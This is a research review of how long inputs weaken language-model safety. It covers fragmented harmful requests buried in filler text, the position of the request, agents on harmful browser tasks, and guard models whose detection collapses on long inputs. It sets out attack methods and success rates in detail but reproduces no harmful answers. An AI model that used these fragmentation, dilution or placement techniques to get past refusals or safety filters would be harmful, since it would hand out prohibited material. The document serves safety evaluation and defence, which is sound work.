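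Measurements of models' internal activity give some support to the idea of a diluted refusal signal. Zhao and colleagues identified such a signal in Qwen3-14B by comparing its internal activity on harmful and harmless requests. Removing the signal raised the attack success rate from 11% to 91%, and adding it cut compliance with harmless requests from 94% to 1%. As they lengthened the puzzle reasoning from 1,000 to 47,000 tokens, the signal weakened for harmful requests and stayed about the same for harmless ones. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama-3.1-8B. A simple classifier that read the model's internal state at the harmful question still scored it 0.907 for harm, but at the end of the input the score fell from 0.846 with two questions to 0.171 with ten. Zhao and colleagues found that the model gave relatively less attention to the harmful words as the reasoning grew, whereas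 Kim and colleagues found more attention to the harmful question in successful attacks than in failed ones, which suggests that a model can detect the harm and still not refuse.

Extra tasks may also reduce refusals because they dictate part of the response. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) tested this kind of demand without an extra task, using short questions about hazardous knowledge. Models refused a substantial share of the questions when they could answer freely, but almost never when they had to choose among four options. They chose correctly about as often on questions they usually refused as on those they never refused. *When Choices Become Risks* (2026) also studied multiple-choice questions and argues that having no valid way to decline pressures a model to complete the task. The overload, puzzle and batch experiments all prescribed parts of the response, so some of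 the lost refusals may come from those demands rather than the work itself.

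## Requests stated outright and requests that must be pieced together

In most of the experiments so far, the input contained the harmful request, though sometimes in encoded form. A long file can also contain the parts of a harmful aim without stating it, so a model has to infer the aim before it can refuse. Fu and colleagues compared the two situations on fifteen models in 2026. When 64,000 tokens of unrelated text included a harmful request word for word, the models behaved safely about 95% of the time on average. When the text contained only fragments of the same aim, they behaved safely 42% of the time.

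### One aim in four forms

The team took the first 100 requests from AdvBench, a 2023 collection of harmful requests, and prepared each in four forms. In the stated form, the request appears verbatim in one passage. The two-fragment form splits the aim into complementary halves. In the three-fragment form, each fragment depends on the one before it, so the model has to follow them in order. In the four-fragment form, some fragments together imply an idea that none of them names, and the model needs that idea to understand the rest.

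Each form appeared either with no added text or at random positions in book text that brought the input to 16,000 or 64,000 tokens. All 1,200 resulting inputs ended with the same neutral question, which asked the model to put together information from the text.

This closing question is the main difference from the benchmarks built on real documents. Lu and colleagues give the example of an article about a city's murder rate, followed by a question about how to carry out a murder. In a task by Huang and colleagues, the model reads a novel and then gets a harmful question about it. In both cases, the harm is clear from the question alone. In the experiment by Fu and colleagues, the closing question is harmless in all four forms, even the stated one, because the harmful request is part of the surrounding text.

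A small Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, wrote the fragments, and a newer one checked all 300 sets. It found that no fragment contained a complete request, and it judged that 295 sets implied the original aim. Leaving out the other five changed the scores of two models by at most about 2 points. However, 161 sets had at least one fragment that hinted at harm, so in more than half of the cases the models had a warning sign before combining anything.

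Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite also scored the responses. Only the top score of 5 counted as unsafe, so a safe response didn't have to be a refusal. It could be vague, or even contain prohibited material, as long as it did not directly do what the original request asked. The rates below are safety rates, and the refusal rates could be considerably lower.

To check the judge, the team also had GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-4o mini score responses from four of the models. Each pair of judges gave the same score 96% to 97% of the time, and Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was between 0.92 and 0.93. This agreement is good evidence that the results don't depend on which of the three models did the scoring. The judges read only the original request and the response, so a long input could not cause scoring errors. But the team did not compare the scores with human ratings, so it could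 have missed mistakes that all three judges made.

### What inference costs and what length adds

The table gives average safety rates for the fifteen models.

| | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request stated | 99.9% | 95.9% | 94.5% |
| Request inferred, average of three forms | 55.6% | 43.2% | 41.9% |
| Gap in points, with 95% interval | 44.4 (40.4 to 48.4) | 52.6 (49.2 to 56.0) | 52.6 (49.2 to 56.1) |

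With no added text, the models behaved safely on 60% of the two-fragment inputs, 54% of the three-fragment inputs and 52% of the four-fragment inputs. Replacing the stated request with fragments therefore lowered safety by 40 to 48 points before the team added any filler. At 64,000 tokens, the rates for the three forms were between 40% and 45%, so length took away another 12 to 15 points. For the average of the three forms, the total fall divides like this:

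99.9 − 41.9 = (99.9 − 55.6) + (55.6 − 41.9) = 44.3 + 13.7

By this count, inference accounts for about three quarters of the fall. The split depends on the order of the steps, but inference is the larger part either way. Adding the filler first causes a drop of only 5.4 points, and switching to fragments then causes a drop of 52.6. Most of the loss from length came early, with 12.4 of the 13.7 points lost by 16,000 tokens.

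Fu and colleagues calculated the intervals by resampling the 100 requests 10,000 times. They caution that the intervals alone don't establish that the gap grew with length. They could have added that the choice of requests is unlikely to explain the growth, since the interval for no added text ends at 48.4 and the one for 16,000 tokens starts at 49.2. The intervals don't account for the choice of models, because every resample used the same fifteen.

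The averages also hide two quite different patterns. The next table shows six of the models. For the three marked 520, the team repeated the experiment on all of AdvBench.

| Model | Requests | Stated, no added text | Stated, 64,000 tokens | Inferred, no added text | Inferred, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 100% | 91% | 23.7% | 16.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 100% | 97% | 33.3% | 34.0% |
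| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 100% | 55% | 27.0% | 6.0% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 520 | 100% | 96.3% | 64.6% | 44.3% |
| GPT-oss-20b | 520 | 100% | 99.2% | 86.2% | 51.4% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 520 | 100% | 96.7% | 91.1% | 46.3% |

GPT-4.1's safety rate fell 76 points when the model had to infer the request, and only 8 more as the text grew, because it was already low. GPT-oss-120b's rate fell 9 points with inference and 45 with length. A developer who tested GPT-oss-120b separately on long inputs with stated requests and on short inputs with fragments would have found it at least 91% safe both times, but combining long text with fragments more than halved its safety rate. The average of the fifteen models describes neither pattern well. It probably also understates how much length can reduce the safety of a model that handles short fragments safely, because several models had low safety rates before the text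 grew.

Longer inputs did not lower every score. GPT-4o mini's rate for inferred requests fell to 27.3% at 16,000 tokens, then rose to 34.0% at 64,000. That is only about two responses in 300 above where it started, so length probably made no difference to it. On four-fragment inputs, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 18% to 11% and then recovered to 14%. GPT-5.2, which averaged 78% on inferred requests, scored lowest at 16,000 tokens, not 64,000.

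The larger test and two other repeats make it unlikely that the gap comes from an unusual set of requests or fragments. (The paper gives 24,960 evaluations for the larger test, which would fit four models, but it reports only three.) When Qwen3-Next-80B wrote the fragments instead of the Google model, GPT-oss-20b's average for inferred requests fell from 85.7% to 51.0% as the text grew, compared with a fall from 89.0% to 48.0% with the original fragments. On 100 requests from HarmBench, the gap at 64,000 tokens was smaller but still between 20 and 41 points for the two GPT-oss models. Although the paper's title asks about reasoning models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o mini, which don't write out reasoning before they answer, also had large gaps.

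### Plain requests in long text

Contrary to a common claim, most of these models still refused harmful requests buried in long text. At 64,000 tokens, the average refusal rate for stated requests was 94.5%. Gemini 3 Flash, which fell from 100% to 55%, accounted for more than half of the shortfall. The other fourteen models averaged about 97% (calculated here).

That is a much smaller effect than Shah and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B, or Kim, Lee and colleagues in Llama-3.1-70B. The main reason may be that these models are newer. The test was also easier in some ways. The filler was unrelated to the request, no jailbreak instruction came with it, and developers have had years to train their models on requests like those in AdvBench. On HarmBench, the rates for stated requests were slightly lower, falling from 98% to 92% in GPT-oss-20b and also by 6 points in GPT-oss-120b.

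Gemini 3 Flash and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B show that recent models can still fail the way older models did. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model that the team tested separately, behaved safely on only 72% of stated requests. These results are reason enough to test each model, though neither supports a general rule that long text stops models from refusing.

The high scores for stated requests may also slightly overstate how often the models refuse. The closing question is about information in the text, but in the stated form the text contains a request and no information. A model could reply that it found nothing to describe, or ignore the passage because developers train models not to obey instructions in documents. Either response would count as safe without being a refusal.

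GPT-oss-20b shows some evidence of this. When harmless requests were stated outright, it understood them 95% of the time with no added text but only 75% of the time at 64,000 tokens. If it missed harmful requests equally often, up to a quarter of its safe responses at that length could come from failing to understand the request. Even without those responses, its safe-response rate would still be far higher than for requests it had to infer.

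Part of the gap may also come from providers' filters rather than the models themselves. The team reached all fifteen models through OpenRouter, which Hadeliya and colleagues used for most of theirs, and any filter a provider ran would catch a request stated outright more easily than one scattered in fragments.

### Fragments also supply the answer

Stated and inferred requests also differ in how much harmful information they can contain, and the main comparison can't separate this difference from the effect of inference. A stated request contains no harmful information, so the model being tested has to answer from its own knowledge. The fragments in an inferred request are factual statements written by a model that was free to include technical details, so the tested model can produce a harmful answer largely by rearranging what it has read.

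Supplied material can have a large effect even when the model doesn't have to infer the request. In the retrieval experiment by Indira Saravanan and Fraser, the question was stated outright, yet adding an article that contained the answer raised the share of harmful answers by at least 30 points. That experiment used different models and scoring, so the figure doesn't apply directly here, but a similar effect could account for much of the 40 to 48 points that appear to come from inference in this comparison.

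The researchers could help settle this by adding a condition that puts all the information from the fragments in one passage, names the harmful aim there, and ends with the same neutral question. If models refused those inputs, the gap would be due to the missing statement of the aim. If they answered, the supplied material would be the better explanation. One comparison already suggests that the material doesn't fully explain the gap, at least in GPT-oss-120b, which behaved more safely when the same fragments were next to each other.

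The effect of length doesn't have this problem, because the fragments stay the same as the text around them grows. GPT-oss-120b's safety rate fell from 91% with no added text to 46% at 64,000 tokens. This is the cleanest result in the study, but it is the least visible in the averages.

The supplied material also affects how much harm an unsafe answer does. If a user already has all the fragments, a summary of them adds little. The judge's ratings couldn't reflect this, since the judge wasn't given the fragments. Some answers went beyond the fragments. In one published example with four fragments, GPT-oss-20b added practical details that none of the four contained.

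It's also debatable whether a model should always refuse these inputs. The user asks for a summary of some technical statements and gives no purpose, as a security analyst or a teacher might. Only the researchers know the harmful aim, because they wrote the fragments to match it. The results by subject fit this concern. On the 28 requests about cybercrime, the models behaved safely 98% of the time with stated requests and 33% with inferred ones, averaged over all three lengths. For the 11 requests about harassment and bullying, the figures were 97% and 62%. Computer security has a larger legitimate literature describing attacks in detail than harassment does, so fragments about it may look more like ordinary documentation. But answering every input of this kind would be hard to defend, and the gap appeared in all seven subject categories.

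The team treats the three inferred forms as levels of increasing reasoning difficulty. But it acknowledges that the forms also differ in the number of fragments and how those fragments depend on each other, so it can't attribute score differences to reasoning alone. The expected order also doesn't hold for every model. At 64,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Flash behaved safely on 14% of the four-fragment inputs and 2% of the others. If reasoning were what weakened the model's caution, it should have behaved safely less often on the harder four-fragment inputs.

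### Putting the pieces together and seeing the harm

Fu and colleagues also tested whether models could combine fragments at all. For each harmful request, they created a harmless counterpart from the same field, divided it in the same way and asked the same neutral question. They measured how often the model worked out the harmless aim.

| Model | Harmless aim worked out, 64,000 tokens | Safe on harmful aim, 64,000 tokens |
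|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20b | 95% to 100% | 40% to 53% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 95% to 100% | 37% to 44% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95% to 100% | 2% to 14% |

The ranges cover the three inferred forms. Every published accuracy figure in this control is a multiple of 5, which suggests about 20 cases per condition rather than the full 100. One mistake would then move a figure by 5 points, and GPT-oss-20b's 75% on stated harmless requests would be 15 correct out of 20. Even so, the results for fragments are close enough to perfect that a small sample hardly matters.

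The control is more useful for interpreting the safe answers than for explaining the failures. At 64,000 tokens, these three models could still combine the fragments almost every time, so their safe answers probably didn't come from an inability to do so. In the agent experiments, by contrast, some models did less harm with long inputs because they could no longer do anything. The team presents the control as evidence that models don't fail because they can't find and combine the fragments, but that inability would normally make a model look safer, since an answer that misses the aim can't score 5.

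It is much less clear whether the models recognised the harm when they answered. According to one version of the abstract, models often infer the harmful objective and then comply. The current results section is more cautious and says that success with harmless fragments does not directly establish how a model processes harmful ones. This caution is justified because a model can collect the fragments and arrange them into a coherent procedure without ever classifying that procedure as harmful. The control with harmless fragments tests whether a model can collect and arrange them, but not whether it recognises a harmful result.

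The model's written reasoning is better evidence. The team sorted GPT-oss-20b's responses to fragments at 16,000 tokens by what its reasoning showed. At medium reasoning effort, 60% were safe. In 21.7%, the model combined the fragments but did not identify the result as harmful, and in 17.7% it gave a warning and complied anyway. So more than half of the unsafe responses were failures to notice the harm. With less reasoning, such failures made up a larger share. Huang and colleagues drew the same distinction in their multiple-choice options.

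These figures come from one model, and written reasoning is an imperfect record of what leads to an answer, so the model could have detected the harm without mentioning it. Still, the published examples show both kinds of failure. In one, the reasoning is a few lines about which steps to include and doesn't mention harm. In another, the reasoning cites the rule against step-by-step help with wrongdoing, concludes that a description is allowed, and plans one. The judge gave that response a 4, so it counts as safe.

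In GPT-oss-20b, at least, the model inferred the harm and complied anyway in some of the failures, but probably not in most of them. A general instruction to consider the potential harm of the combined information made all three models that the team tried it on much safer. This suggests that the models often had the knowledge to recognise the harm but didn't apply it by default when nobody had stated the aim.

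### What developers publish

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, provide little information about how the newest models behave on long inputs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, gives results for single harmful prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt, 96.3% of the responses did not facilitate the requested harm. The rate was 98.5% in Anthropic's chat service, which adds safety instructions. The card also reports on conversations in which a simulated user gradually steers the model towards harm, but it does not break down any of these rates by input length. Its section on long context is in the chapter on capabilities.

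The conversations don't isolate the effect of length. The user applies more pressure as each conversation gets longer, so a drop in safety could come from either. The conversations also contain no long documents like those that hid the fragments in the academic study.

Anthropic reports a weakness similar to the one with requests split into fragments. Across several subjects, Claude Opus 5's failures were concentrated in requests presented as a mockup, fiction or role-play, where the model was more likely to write things it might have declined if the harmful intent had been clearer. These framings disguise a request rather than divide it, but in both cases the model has less evidence of what the user wants.

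Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, summarises its harmful-request results under the same two types of test and doesn't mention input length in that summary. Opus 5.5 gave harmless responses to single prompts slightly less often than Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on October 7, has headings for safe completions, challenging prompts, jailbreaks, multi-turn jailbreaks and prompt injection, but none for harmful requests in long inputs. Some of the prompts under those headings may be long, but without separate results for them, a score of 96% or 98% could hide a drop like Gemini 3 Flash's, which was perfectly safe on stated requests until the team added the books.

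## Where in the input the request stands

A request can come before, after or inside a long report. Most of the experiments described so far kept it in one place, but that place differed between studies. In the main test by Shah and colleagues, the request came before the related text, while in the test with the book about horses it came after. Some of the disagreement between such studies could therefore come from where they put the request.

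In the few tests that moved the request itself, models usually behaved worst when it came first. The evidence covers only a handful of models, most of them from 2024. It also doesn't make the end of the input a safe place, because several attacks succeed with the request there. (Chen and colleagues vary position for guard models too, which a later section covers.)

### One request at different depths

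Shah and colleagues kept the total input at 20,000 tokens of related text and moved the harmful request from the beginning towards the end. They measured the attack success rate and the non-refusal rate at each position.

Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate and non-refusal rate both fell steadily as the request moved later in the text, meaning that the model gave fewer harmful answers and refused more often. Both rates were also lower for Qwen2.5-7B with the request at the end than at the beginning, but they did not change steadily in between. Its attack success rate was lowest and its non-refusal rate highest when the request was between a quarter and halfway through the text.

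Shah and colleagues think Qwen missed the request in the middle of the input, much as older models missed facts there in retrieval tests. Attack success and refusal rate were both lowest at that position, so it would look safest for this model if judged by attack success alone and least safe if judged by refusal rate.

The wording around the request changed slightly with its position, so position was not quite the only thing that varied. A short phrase linked the request to the text below it, above it or both. In the middle version, the request also ran straight on into the rest of the text, which could have made it easier to miss.

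### The same test on a browser agent

A second experiment avoids the wording problem. Shah and colleagues tested an agent based on GPT-4o on BrowserART, a collection of harmful tasks for agents that operate a web browser, partly adapted from HarmBench. They moved only the block of the prompt that stated the goal. It came either soon after the general instructions or last, after the list of available actions, the contents of the web page, the agent's earlier actions and a worked example. These other parts kept the same wording and order.

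The attack success rate was higher when the goal was near the front, both for plain requests and for several kinds of jailbreak, including requests rewritten by people and strings found by an automated search. The wording stayed the same, so it probably doesn't explain the gap between the first and last positions in the main test either. The agent experiment had no middle position, so it can't rule out wording as a cause of Qwen's dip.

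The size of the effect on an agent may not carry over to a chatbot. The agent chooses one action per prompt, so it rereads the goal and can refuse at every step. A modest effect on each decision could therefore look very large by the end of a task. Suppose the agent refuses 2% of the time per step with the goal first and 10% with the goal last (invented figures), and that the steps are independent. It would then get through ten steps without refusing 82% of the time with the goal first and 35% with the goal last.

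*LongSafety* could have provided much more evidence of this kind. Lu and colleagues collected nearly 50,000 answers, half with the request before the document and half with it after, but their safety rate combines the two, so it doesn't show which order was safer. In two cases they describe, Claude-3.5-haiku and Llama-3.1-70B each gave an unsafe answer when the request came first and a safe one when it came last. Lu and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases show only that the effect can occur in a larger model and in a commercial one. Separate rates for the two orders would be the most useful addition to the evidence on position, and they could be calculated from the existing answers.

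### Why an early request might escape refusal

One explanation from Shah and colleagues, mentioned earlier, is that refusals in safety training mostly come straight after the request. They also suggest that models give more weight to nearby text as they write, which would make a distant request count for less. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they suggest that models prioritize early text and neglect instructions that come late.

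Those two views about attention are hard to reconcile. If nearby text counts for more, the last thing the model reads should have the most influence, but if models neglect late instructions, it should have little. Both views predict fewer harmful answers when the request comes last, either because the model attends closely to the request, recognises the harm and refuses, or because it neglects the request and writes about something else. The table shows what each explanation predicts when the request moves from the beginning to the end.

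| Explanation | Refusals of harmful requests | Answers that miss the request | Success on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pairs requests with immediate refusals | Rise | Little change | Little change |
| Nearby text counts for more | Rise | Fall | Rises |
| Models neglect late instructions | Fall | Rise | Falls |

The Llama result counts against neglect. If the model had overlooked late requests, its non-refusal rate would have gone up for them, but it went down. Shah and colleagues detected refusals by their opening phrases, so they may have counted some replies that only apologised for missing information as refusals. But neglect could explain the result only if such replies became much more common as the request moved towards the end, and there's no obvious reason why they would.

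Results on ordinary instructions also don't support the idea that models neglect requests in certain positions. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) examined how often models followed each instruction in a list and found no consistent link between an instruction's position and whether models obeyed it. This evidence is only indirect, because the paper tested lists of instructions rather than long documents.

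There is better evidence that text near the end strongly influences refusal. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) added one fixed safety demonstration to attacks on Llama-3.1-8B that contained 32 harmful example dialogues. The attacks still succeeded 58% to 80% of the time with the demonstration at the start, but at most 4.5% of the time with it at the end, after the harmful request. Nearness to the end clearly mattered a great deal in that experiment, although it moved a safety demonstration rather than the request.

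Research on where in the input a model's refusal forms gives some support to the training explanation. Chat systems add a few fixed markers between the user's last word and the model's reply. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that models' internal activity at the end of the instruction grouped inputs by whether they were harmful, while activity at the end of these markers grouped them by whether the model refused. Removing the markers cut the refusal rate on harmful instructions from 100% to 85.3% in Llama-2-7B and from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama-3-8B.

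If recognising harm and deciding to refuse happen at different points in the input, a long text between those points could weaken the connection. The batch experiments described earlier found a similar pattern in Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier could still detect harm at the harmful question, but much less well at the end of a long batch. The study of the markers removed them rather than moving them further from the request, so it doesn't directly show the effect of distance.

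Putting harmless requests at the same positions in the same text would distinguish between the explanations. Researchers would need to record how often the model carries out these requests, and sort its answers to harmful requests into refusals, harmful answers and answers that miss the point. If harmless requests succeed more often at the end and harmful ones meet more refusals there, text closer to the answer has more influence on it. If harmless requests fail at the end and harmful ones produce answers about the filler, late instructions have less influence. If position changes only the refusals, the training data is the most likely cause, and adding examples in which a refusal follows a long text should remove the difference in refusals between positions.

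### Agents that do more harm when the task comes last

Hadeliya and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast agents a harmful task with random filler either before or after it. Both agents' harm scores fell more slowly when the filler came first, so they completed more of the task when it was near the end of the input. This seems at first to contradict Shah and colleagues.

Hadeliya and colleagues attribute this to the distance between the instructions and the point where the agent starts to act. That distance is short when the task comes last, but putting the filler last creates a long gap, which is rare in training. Their explanation is close to the nearby-text explanation, and it's the opposite of what we would expect if agents neglected late instructions.

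The two experiments can both be right, because a harm score depends on ability as well as refusal. As a simplification, treat every refused run as harmless. Then

average harm = (1 − refusal rate) × average harm in the runs not refused

If nearby text counts for more, moving the request to the end increases both the refusal rate and the harm in the remaining runs. Which of them matters more depends on the model. Suppose a capable model's refusal rate rises from 20% to 60%, while the harm in its other runs rises from 0.70 to 0.75. Its average harm falls from 0.56 to 0.30. Now suppose another model rarely refuses but struggles with long inputs. Its refusal rate rises from 5% to 10%, and the harm in its other runs doubles from 0.30 to 0.60. Its average harm rises from about 0.29 to 0.54. (All of these figures are invented.)

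GPT-4.1-nano resembles the second model, since it rarely refused without filler and became much less able when long filler followed the task. Grok 4 Fast refused much more often without filler, but it could not do harmless tasks at all when the filler came last. Its higher harm score with the task at the end could therefore also plausibly be due to greater ability. Hadeliya and colleagues compared the two positions by harm score and reported refusal rates only for filler after the task, so neither agent's results show whether position affected its caution.

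The same reasoning makes the BrowserART result more convincing. If GPT-4o also carries out tasks better when they come last, the agent should have done more harm with the goal at the end. It did less, which suggests that it refused more often. The paper doesn't include a harmless version of the test to check this.

### Moving the pieces of a harmful aim

In a follow-up to their main experiment, Fu and colleagues varied the position of a harmful aim that was split into fragments rather than stated as a request. They divided the filler into four regions, from start to end, and placed the fragments in each region in turn. GPT-oss-120b's safety rate varied little between regions and showed no clear drop in the middle.

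This doesn't contradict Shah and colleagues, because only the fragments moved, and the neutral question that told the model what to do always came last. But it does show a limit to the effect of nearness, since the model was about as safe with fragments at the end, close to the question and the answer, as with fragments at the start. It's unlikely that nearness made the model more cautious but also better at using the fragments, so that the two effects cancelled out, because the model could already combine harmless fragments almost perfectly at every length tested.

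Fu and colleagues also varied the distance between the fragments, placing them side by side or spreading them over a quarter or all of the input. The table gives safety rates averaged over the two-, three- and four-fragment forms.

| Model and arrangement | 1,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120b, side by side | 92.3% | 87.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-oss-120b, within a quarter of the input | 78.7% | 67.2% | 57.0% |
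| GPT-oss-120b, throughout the input | 77.0% | 68.7% | 58.3% |
| GPT-oss-20b, side by side | 78.7% | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| GPT-oss-20b, within a quarter of the input | 80.2% | 71.4% | 66.2% |
| GPT-oss-20b, throughout the input | 75.7% | 74.7% | 66.7% |

For GPT-oss-120b, separating the fragments lowered safety by 14 to 22 points, but the size of the gap hardly mattered. In a 1,000-token input, spreading the fragments over 250 tokens, about two paragraphs, lowered safety nearly as much as spreading them over the whole input. At 16,000 tokens, the model was no safer with the fragments inside a 4,000-token stretch than with them scattered throughout. If distance alone were the cause, safety should have declined more gradually. Perhaps adjacent fragments look like a single passage on a suspicious subject, and even a few sentences of a novel between them break up that impression.

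GPT-oss-20b showed no such pattern. Its safety rates for the three arrangements stayed within 5 points of each other at every length, a difference that chance could easily produce with about 300 inputs per rate. Both models come from the same developer and family, so layout can affect even closely related models differently.

The table also shows that both models became less safe as the input grew, even when the fragments were side by side. Their safety fell by 13 and 9 points between 1,000 and 16,000 tokens.

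### Late requests that succeed

Several attacks work even though the harmful request comes late, including the overload and many-shot attacks described earlier. Shah and colleagues note that, unlike the overload attack, their own method needs the request at the beginning to succeed.

None of those results shows that a late request is more dangerous than an early one, because the researchers didn't compare the two. The attacks might have worked better with the request first. Most also used techniques that weaken refusal, such as a jailbreak instruction or a disguised question, and these could have outweighed any protection from placing the request late.

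The puzzle experiments show that a request can come last in the input and still be thousands of tokens of reasoning away from the answer. Shah and colleagues recommend that designers of document tools move the request to the end. If distance from the answer is what matters, this may help less with models that reason at length.

In the batch experiments, the attack tended to work best when the harmful question was near the start. This agrees with the tests on long text, but distance between a question and its answer can't easily explain it. If a model answers twelve questions in order, the first is separated from its answer by eleven other questions, and the last by eleven answers. Worked answers to maths problems are usually at least as long as the problems, so the last question is probably no closer to its answer than the first. A better explanation may be that refusal is largely determined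 as the model begins to write, when the last question is the most recent text it has processed. The finding about the markers after the instruction fits this idea, but nobody has tested it on batches.

### How far the pattern extends

In every comparison of first and last place that bears on caution, models were less safe, on the whole, when the harmful request came first than when it came last. This was true of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, the GPT-4o agent and the models given batches. The effect of placing the request in the middle depends on the model. Llama's results changed steadily there, while Qwen apparently missed the request. Position also affects how often a model completes a harmful task, but that effect depends on the model's ability, so a developer can't predict it from the refusal rate.

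Newer models may have much less of this weakness, at least for plain requests. In their main experiment, Fu and colleagues placed the stated requests at random positions in 64,000 tokens of text. Excluding Gemini 3 Flash, fourteen models gave only 37 unsafe answers to 1,400 such inputs (calculated here). About a quarter of the requests, or 350, should have fallen in the first quarter of the text. Even if all 37 unsafe answers had come from those inputs, the models would have behaved safely on about 89% of them.

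That figure is for harmful requests placed inside the text, with a neutral question at the end. It may not hold when the user opens with a harmful request and then pastes in a document. Gemini 3 Flash gave unsafe answers to 45 of its 100 inputs, enough that the request's position could have had a large effect. Sorting those answers by position would show whether it did.

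## Safety filters that read long inputs

A separate filter can still stop a harmful request that the answering model fails to refuse. One popular kind is the guard model, which can check the user's input, the model's answer or both. Many guard models are language models trained mostly on short text, so a long document could weaken the filter as well as the model it protects. Chen and colleagues tested 15 guard configurations and found that, on average, the guards flagged 73% of harmful passages in 256-word inputs but only 23% in 32,768-word inputs.

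### Why services add a guard

The main reason to add a filter is that current training methods don't make models refuse harmful requests reliably enough, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). The team works at Google DeepMind and wrote about filters for its Gemini models. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) adds the practical reason that a developer can update a filter, or attach one to an existing system, without retraining the answering model.

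Filters also have drawbacks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a study of filters for Anthropic's Claude, reports that they increased refusals by 0.38% on a sample of 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. Even a small rise in refusals matters when almost all users ask for something harmless. Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack when they set their filters' thresholds.

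Long inputs can affect filters that check the answer as well as those that check the prompt. An answer in coded language may look harmless without the user's request, so *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) proposes a classifier that judges each answer together with the input that produced it. But if the input includes a long report, the classifier has to read that too.

### A harmful passage in an encyclopedia

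Chen and colleagues adapted the needle-in-a-haystack test to guards. They took short prompts and model answers already labelled safe or unsafe from 17 safety benchmarks and surrounded each one with text from English Wikipedia. The inputs came in eight lengths, each double the one before. Each length had 2,200 inputs with an unsafe text and 1,600 with a safe one (calculated here from the published totals). The team tested 13 guards. Two have a middle label, "controversial", and the team scored them under both a strict and a loose reading of it, which makes 15 configurations.

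Unsafe recall is the share of unsafe inputs that a guard labels unsafe, and safe recall is the share of safe inputs that it labels safe. The table shows six of the 15 configurations and the average of all 15 (calculated for this report).

| Guard | Unsafe recall, 256 words | Unsafe recall, 4,096 words | Unsafe recall, 32,768 words | Safe recall, 256 words | Safe recall, 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
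| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% | 81.1% | 79.9% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% | 67.2% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% | 84.8% | 95.3% |
| LlamaGuard4-12B | 55.5% | 9.1% | 7.3% | 92.6% | 98.6% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 41.5% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 100.0% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% | 83.8% | 56.9% |
| Average of 15 | 73.1% | 43.8% | 23.0% | 86.7% | 88.0% |

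Average unsafe recall fell by 50 points, with more than half of that loss occurring by 4,096 words. The guards WildGuard and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard were within 3 points of each other on the shortest inputs, but on the longest, WildGuard flagged 2 of the 2,200 unsafe inputs and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard flagged about 1,500. A developer who compared them only on short prompts would have missed this difference. Three guards recovered slightly at the longest lengths, although the paper describes the decline as monotonic. LlamaGuard4, for example, rose from 7.0% at 16,384 words to 7.3%.

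Average safe recall hardly changed. The paper's text reports a fall of 1.3 points, but its figures average to a rise of 1.3. This stability offers limited reassurance, because a guard that labels everything safe has perfect safe recall, and ShieldGemma labeled all of the longest inputs safe.

The sum of the two recalls is a fairer measure of how well a guard tells safe inputs from unsafe ones. A guard that flagged 30% of inputs at random would have an unsafe recall of 30% and a safe recall of 70%, which add up to 100%. Random flagging at any other rate gives the same total. At 32,768 words, LlamaGuard4's recalls add up to 106%, barely better than guessing, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard's add up to 149%.

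The filler may also have made safe recall look better than it would be in practice. Chen and colleagues discarded any Wikipedia text that at least one of a group of guards marked unsafe. That was sensible, because unsafe filler might have made the label on the whole input wrong. But real reports and web pages contain borderline sentences that set off false alarms, and longer documents contain more of them.

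### When a guard gives no verdict

On long inputs, some guards began to produce outputs without a readable verdict. At 32,768 words, these made up 39.7% of WildGuard's outputs, 36.0% of NemotronGuardV3's and about 7% of two other guards'. Chen and colleagues counted them as wrong answers, which is why WildGuard's two recalls both fell and add up to well below 100%.

WildGuard's near-zero recall therefore reflects both unreadable outputs and unsafe inputs that it called safe. It gave 1,509 unreadable outputs at that length and got 689 safe inputs wrong, so at least 820 of the unreadable outputs were for unsafe inputs, or 37% of all unsafe inputs (calculated here). By the same reasoning, it called at least 31% of the unsafe inputs safe. A service that blocked every input without a readable verdict would stop the unsafe inputs that produced unreadable outputs, but it would also block many harmless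 documents.

WildGuard is built on a Mistral model with a context window of about 32,000 tokens, so the longest inputs, at 32,768 words or roughly 44,000 tokens, were probably too long for it. But its recall had already fallen to 13.7% at 4,096 words, which fits easily within that window.

### Dilution and length

Adding filler makes an input longer, and it also makes the harmful passage a smaller part of the whole. Chen and colleagues define the passage's share as

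s = words in the harmful passage / words in the whole input

A 50-word passage makes up 10% of a 500-word input but only about 0.16% of a 32,000-word input. The team calls this fall in share "dilution." The passage would have to grow to 3,200 words to make up 10% of the longer input.

A second set of inputs, meant to separate dilution from length, had no filler. Each input repeated an unsafe passage until it reached the target length, so the whole input was harmful at any length. These results are averages across the 13 guards, using the strict setting for the two that have one.

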